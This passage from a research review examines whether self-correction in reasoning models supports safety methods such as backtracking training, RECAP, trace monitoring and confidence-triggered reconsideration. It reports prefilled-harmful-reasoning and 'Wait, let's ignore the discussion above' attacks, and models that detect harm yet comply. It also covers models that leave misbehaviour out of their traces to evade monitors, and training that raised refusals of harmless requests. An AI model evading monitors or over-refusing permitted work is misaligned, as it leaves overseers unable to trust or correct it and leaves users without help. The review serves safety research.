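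## What do the findings mean for safety methods that rely on self-correction?

Safety methods that rely on self-correction make different assumptions about it. The table matches four of these methods to the tests of signal, change, use and benefit. Here, benefit means that a safe answer becomes more likely, as well as a correct one.

| Method | What it assumes | Tests it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to turn back from a harmful course | The written reversal leads to the safe answer | Change, use and benefit |
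| Reading traces for second thoughts | Expressions of doubt follow real trouble | Signal |
| Prompting a model to reconsider when it is uncertain | The measure of uncertainty picks out bad answers, and a second look improves them | Signal (in the measure) and benefit |
| Cutting reflection to save tokens | The removed passages don't help | No benefit from those passages |

### Training a model to turn back

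An ordinary language model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. To counter this, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained two small models to write a special reset token. When a model writes the token, the software hides everything before it from the user, and the model starts again with the hidden text still in its context.

The models first learned from examples in which a harmful opening led to a reset and a safe answer. This had little effect, and Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts. In a second stage, the models learned from pairs of answers to prefer a reset over a fully harmful answer, and a safe answer without a reset over a reset that led to a harmful one. Llama then reset on 49.9% of the prompts. Its rate of unsafe answers was 1.5%, compared with 5.2% after the same training without resets. For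 Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without.

The researchers also tested whether using the resets matters, by making the reset token much less probable while Llama was answering. The rate of unsafe answers doubled to about 3%, so the resets do prevent some harm, but this is still well below 5.2%. Unless the model still reset sometimes, part of the improvement must come from better first attempts, as it did when models learned maths from traces full of reflection.

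*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) describes a more precise version, in which the model names the type of violation and goes back a set number of tokens. The paper also shows that such training can worsen performance on general requests. A model trained on data made with an earlier method of this kind won only 28.2% of comparisons with a standard model on these requests.

In a reasoning model, the turn can come in the trace, before the final answer begins. *SafeKey* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that small models trained on R1's traces usually begin by restating the request. The next sentence tends to indicate whether the answer will be safe. If it is something like "Hmm, this is concerning", the answer probably will be. Zhou and colleagues call this the safety "aha moment".

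The models often had the information they needed for such a moment and didn't use it. The team collected 148 restatements from successful jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. When the same model saw only its restatement, it recognised the request as unsafe 80.4% of the time.

SafeKey adds two training tasks to ordinary fine-tuning. In one, a small classifier predicts from the activations before the key sentence whether the request is safe, and training adjusts the model to make this prediction easier. In the other, the model writes the key sentence from its restatement of the request, with the request itself hidden. On the four harder test sets, SafeKey lowered the rate of harmful answers by 9.6 percentage points on average compared with fine-tuning alone. It also made the models more cautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous. The 7-billion-parameter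 model answered 70.4% of these, down from 77.2%.

These results show that the training works, but not that the key sentence causes the safe answer, because none of the experiments altered that sentence while keeping the rest of the trace fixed. The classifier exercise, which acts on activations from before the sentence, produced most of the improvement by itself. The sentence also comes before the model has started on the harmful task, so the model may not be correcting anything.

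*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested whether the trace affects refusal. Four open models wrote five traces for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers from each trace. Answers from the same trace varied much less than answers to the same request from different traces, so the trace influences whether a model refuses.

Sometimes a single sentence determined whether the model complied. Yamaguchi and colleagues supplied an opening and had a Llama model trained on R1's traces continue it 15 times. The model never complied after "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", but complied almost completely after "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". Neither sentence expresses a second thought, so an early choice of words can settle the outcome without any change of mind. However, the researchers chose this request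 from a group in which the trace made a large difference, and the decision formed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

### Overriding flawed reasoning

Reasoning models that recover easily from a planted error in a maths problem may still follow a harmful opening. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-parameter model the first 200 words of a trace from a much less safe model. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1%.

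Their remedy, RECAP, is reinforcement learning in which half of the safety prompts come with up to 500 words of flawed reasoning. This reasoning supports complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The model continues from there and earns reward only for its final answer, so it has to abandon the supplied reasoning to score well. The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces.

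| Test | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests: safe answers | 96.8% | 99.7% |
| The same, with a harmful start to the trace | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| The same, with the whole trace replaced by harmful reasoning | 70.3% | 98.1% |
| WildJailbreak: safe answers | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Fortress (expert-written jailbreaks): safe answers | 68.9% | 86.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous: helpful answers | 78.0% | 91.9% |

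The gains on jailbreaks are the most encouraging. Those prompts came without any planted flawed reasoning, so the model had learned more than how to spot it. The improvement on harmless requests also shows that RECAP doesn't work by making the model refuse more.

The third row comes closest to testing the effect of the written reversal. The model had to answer immediately after a complete harmful trace, so it could not write "wait" in the trace. Its answers were still safe 98.1% of the time, compared with 98.7% when it could continue the trace. RECAP's safe answers to plain harmful requests therefore hardly depend on a written reversal. The model seems to evaluate the request again when it writes the answer, much as other models gave the right number of eggs after a trace that had it wrong.

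One of the printed traces also ends with a good answer without a reversal. The request is "How to kill a python process?", and the supplied reasoning is a refusal. The trained model never withdraws the refusal, but it writes that it will offer alternatives and then explains how to stop the process.

Reversals may matter more for disguised requests. In another printed trace, the user hides the name of a gun part in unusual characters. The RECAP-trained model decodes the name, writes "But wait", notes that providing such designs could be illegal, and refuses. The model with ordinary training also decodes the name but continues to help. RECAP increased the share of WildJailbreak traces containing self-reflection from 43.9% to 74.2%. Nobody removed those passages and let the model continue, so their effect on the answers is unknown.

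Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that a model trained on another model's flawed traces sees only some of the mistakes it makes by itself. In their method, a separate guard model reads each trace during training and marks the token at which the trace becomes unsafe. The method cuts the trace there and later has the model continue from that point, rewarding it for a safe and helpful answer.

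With this training, Qwen3-8B answered 95.1% of the WildJailbreak prompts safely, compared with 82.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. RECAP reached 80.2% and did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on five of the six safety tests for this model. The comparison comes from a rival team that used different training data, but it suggests RECAP's gains don't extend to every model.

All of these methods perform poorly when the danger is hard to recognise. In one test, the supplied reasoning introduced the harmful aim gradually among innocent-looking steps. Two R1-trained models recovered in 23.5% and 37% of cases after Self-ReSET, and in at most 10.5% after any other method.

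A model can also detect the harm during its reasoning and then comply anyway. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a probe on activations to predict, at each point in a trace, whether the model would refuse. In several models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through the reasoning and dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the trace. The paper attributed this drop mainly to certain attention heads, and removing those heads reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10% in poorly aligned models. An overseer who saw such a model express concern mid-trace could therefore wrongly expect it to refuse.

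There is good evidence that training a model to recover makes its answers safer, but much less that the written reversal is responsible. Developers who only want safer answers can do without evidence about the reversal's role, but they need it if they treat a reversal in the trace as proof that the danger has passed.

### Reading traces for second thoughts

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose many authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argues for reading traces as a safety method. If a model reasons in human language, a monitor, usually another language model, can look for an intention to misbehave. The paper acknowledges that trace monitoring, like every other known method of oversight, will miss some misbehaviour, and recommends using it alongside those methods.

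Self-correction moments matter to a monitor that looks for doubts, but not to one that looks for a plan to cheat. The evidence that these moments signal a real problem is moderately good for arithmetic errors in some models, but it doesn't cover doubts about whether an action is permitted.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, measure how much a monitor can learn from traces. Their metric is

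g-mean² = share of bad cases flagged × share of good cases left alone

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. If "wait" were used as an alarm for planted arithmetic errors, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint would score about 0.55 (0.737 × 0.746).

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* concludes that reading traces can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. This finding concerns whole traces, which consist mostly of plans and calculations, so a trace can reveal misbehaviour very well even if every "wait" in it is a habit.

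The outlook for monitoring reasoning traces has worsened during 2026. In March, OpenAI reported that models had surprisingly little control over what their traces contained, and that this control decreased with further training after pretraining. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase that control. Better pretraining also helps models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

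Both trends could weaken the signal in self-correction moments. A model that does more of its reasoning without writing it down may also correct more errors that way, and a model that controls its trace can leave doubts out of it. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, the traces of its recent Astra model already contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

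An imperfect signal can still be useful for trace monitoring. If 100 of the 100,000 steps in a collection of traces were bad, and "wait" followed bad and good steps at the rates measured for arithmetic errors in OLMo-3, flagging every step followed by "wait" would catch 74 bad steps and about 25,400 good ones. Only about one flagged step in 345 would be bad, but a reviewer would find 74 of the 100 bad steps by reading about a quarter of the material. A random quarter would contain about 25 bad steps.

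The rates could be much worse for deliberate misbehaviour, because a model carrying out a harmful plan has made no mistake by the standard of that plan and may have no doubt to express.

### Asking for a second look

Some developers may prefer to prompt a model to reconsider whenever a measure of its confidence drops. The wording of the trace then doesn't matter, because the confidence measure triggers the prompt. Developers would still need to find out whether reconsidering corrects more answers than it spoils.

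Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them unsafe. A second look fixes half of the unsafe answers it is applied to and spoils 10% of the good ones, for example by turning a helpful answer into a needless refusal.

| When the model reconsiders | Unsafe answers repaired | Good answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| After every answer | 25 of 50 | 95 of 950 |
| After 40 of the unsafe answers and 100 of the good ones | 20 | 10 |

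The same prompt is harmful in the first row and helpful in the second. On maths, reconsideration had mixed results whether it was forced or triggered by a confidence score or a probe.

Those experiments measured whether answers were correct, and a confidence measure that works for correctness may not work for safety, because a model can have high confidence in a harmful answer. For safety, the trigger should estimate whether the request or the answer is harmful, which is closer to what the guard model does in Self-ReSET.

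An invitation to reconsider can also come from an attacker. Peng and colleagues tested an attack that supplies a harmful start to the trace, lets the model answer, then adds a sentence beginning "Wait, let's ignore the discussion above" and repeats the harmful start. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of safe answers fell from 79.2% in the first round to 69.7% in the third. With RECAP, it fell only from 98.7% to 97.4%. The test shows that a restart can lead a model away from a safe answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the invitation, because the attack also repeats the harmful text.

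### Cutting reflection to save tokens

Shortening reasoning traces is attractive because many checks only confirm an answer the model already has, and many steps have no effect on the answer. Developers usually judge the shortened traces by accuracy on maths problems, which doesn't show whether the removed passages contributed to safety. Direct measurements of this in reasoning models are hard to find.

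The reset-token experiment offers some guidance, although it used ordinary models. A mild penalty on the token recovered most of the lost speed with little change in safety, while the strongest penalty doubled the rate of unsafe answers. Some of the resets were evidently unnecessary, but the model needed others to keep its answers safe.

The RECAP results indirectly estimate how much further reasoning helps reasoning models avoid harmful answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the Llama model was safe in 79.2% of cases when it could continue a harmful trace and 70.3% when it had to answer at once. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the figures were 80.5% and 73.5%. Further reasoning seems to have prevented some harmful answers, though the two conditions may also differ in how much harmful text they supplied. After RECAP training, having to answer at once reduced safety by only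 0.6 points for Llama and 1.6 for Qwen.

The danger of cutting reflection thus depends on the model's training and on where the cut falls. In RECAP's traces with a harmful start, 68.9% of the first self-reflections came after the first quarter of the model's own text, and 12.0% came in the last quarter. Software that stops a trace as soon as the answer looks settled could remove these late reflections. The risk is probably greater for a model like GPT-OSS-20B, whose decision to refuse forms gradually, than for one whose decision is fixed by the end of its first sentence. Developers should run the same safety tests before and after shortening the traces. The tests should include jailbreaks, since plain harmful requests may be too easy to reveal a loss of safety.

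### Checks to make before relying on these methods

An overseer who relies on self-correction markers needs to calibrate them on the model in use, by measuring their hit and false-alarm rates on the same kind of task. These rates can change with further training. RECAP made self-reflection much more common without rewarding reflective wording, so a threshold set before such training may be wrong afterwards.

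**Planted errors** give the tester cases in which the right response is known. They should resemble the failures that matter for safety, so they should be harmful openings, including some from the model's own past traces and some that become harmful only gradually. Each harmful case also needs a harmless counterpart, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would pass. Resampling from the point just before a reversal, as *Thought Anchors* did with maths traces, would show whether the reversal causes the safe answer. For monitoring whole traces, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases most of OpenAI's test data and the code for g-mean².

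Safety methods can combine the text with probes, which may pick up a problem that the model has represented internally but not written down. Comparing the two also helps to locate a failure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats monitoring as a chain of five conditions and recommends looking for the first one that failed. If neither the probe nor the text shows a problem, the model may never have detected it. If only the probe shows it, the model didn't write it down. If both show it and the monitor still raised no alarm, the monitor needs improving.

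OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system of this kind for the company's internal use. The first layer is a set of activation probes, and the second is a language model that reviews the activity. Automated investigation and a human response follow.

The best way to combine the two sources depends on how much harm a missed bad step could do. Suppose that, in the same 100,000 steps, a probe flags 80% of bad steps and 5% of good ones. Reviewing only the steps flagged by both the probe and "wait" would catch 59 of the 100 bad steps, with about 1,270 false alarms, while reviewing every step flagged by either would catch 95, with about 29,100 false alarms. These figures assume that the two sources' errors are independent. If both flags depend on how difficult the problem is, they will tend to miss the same bad steps and raise the same false alarms, so the combination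 needs to be tested separately.
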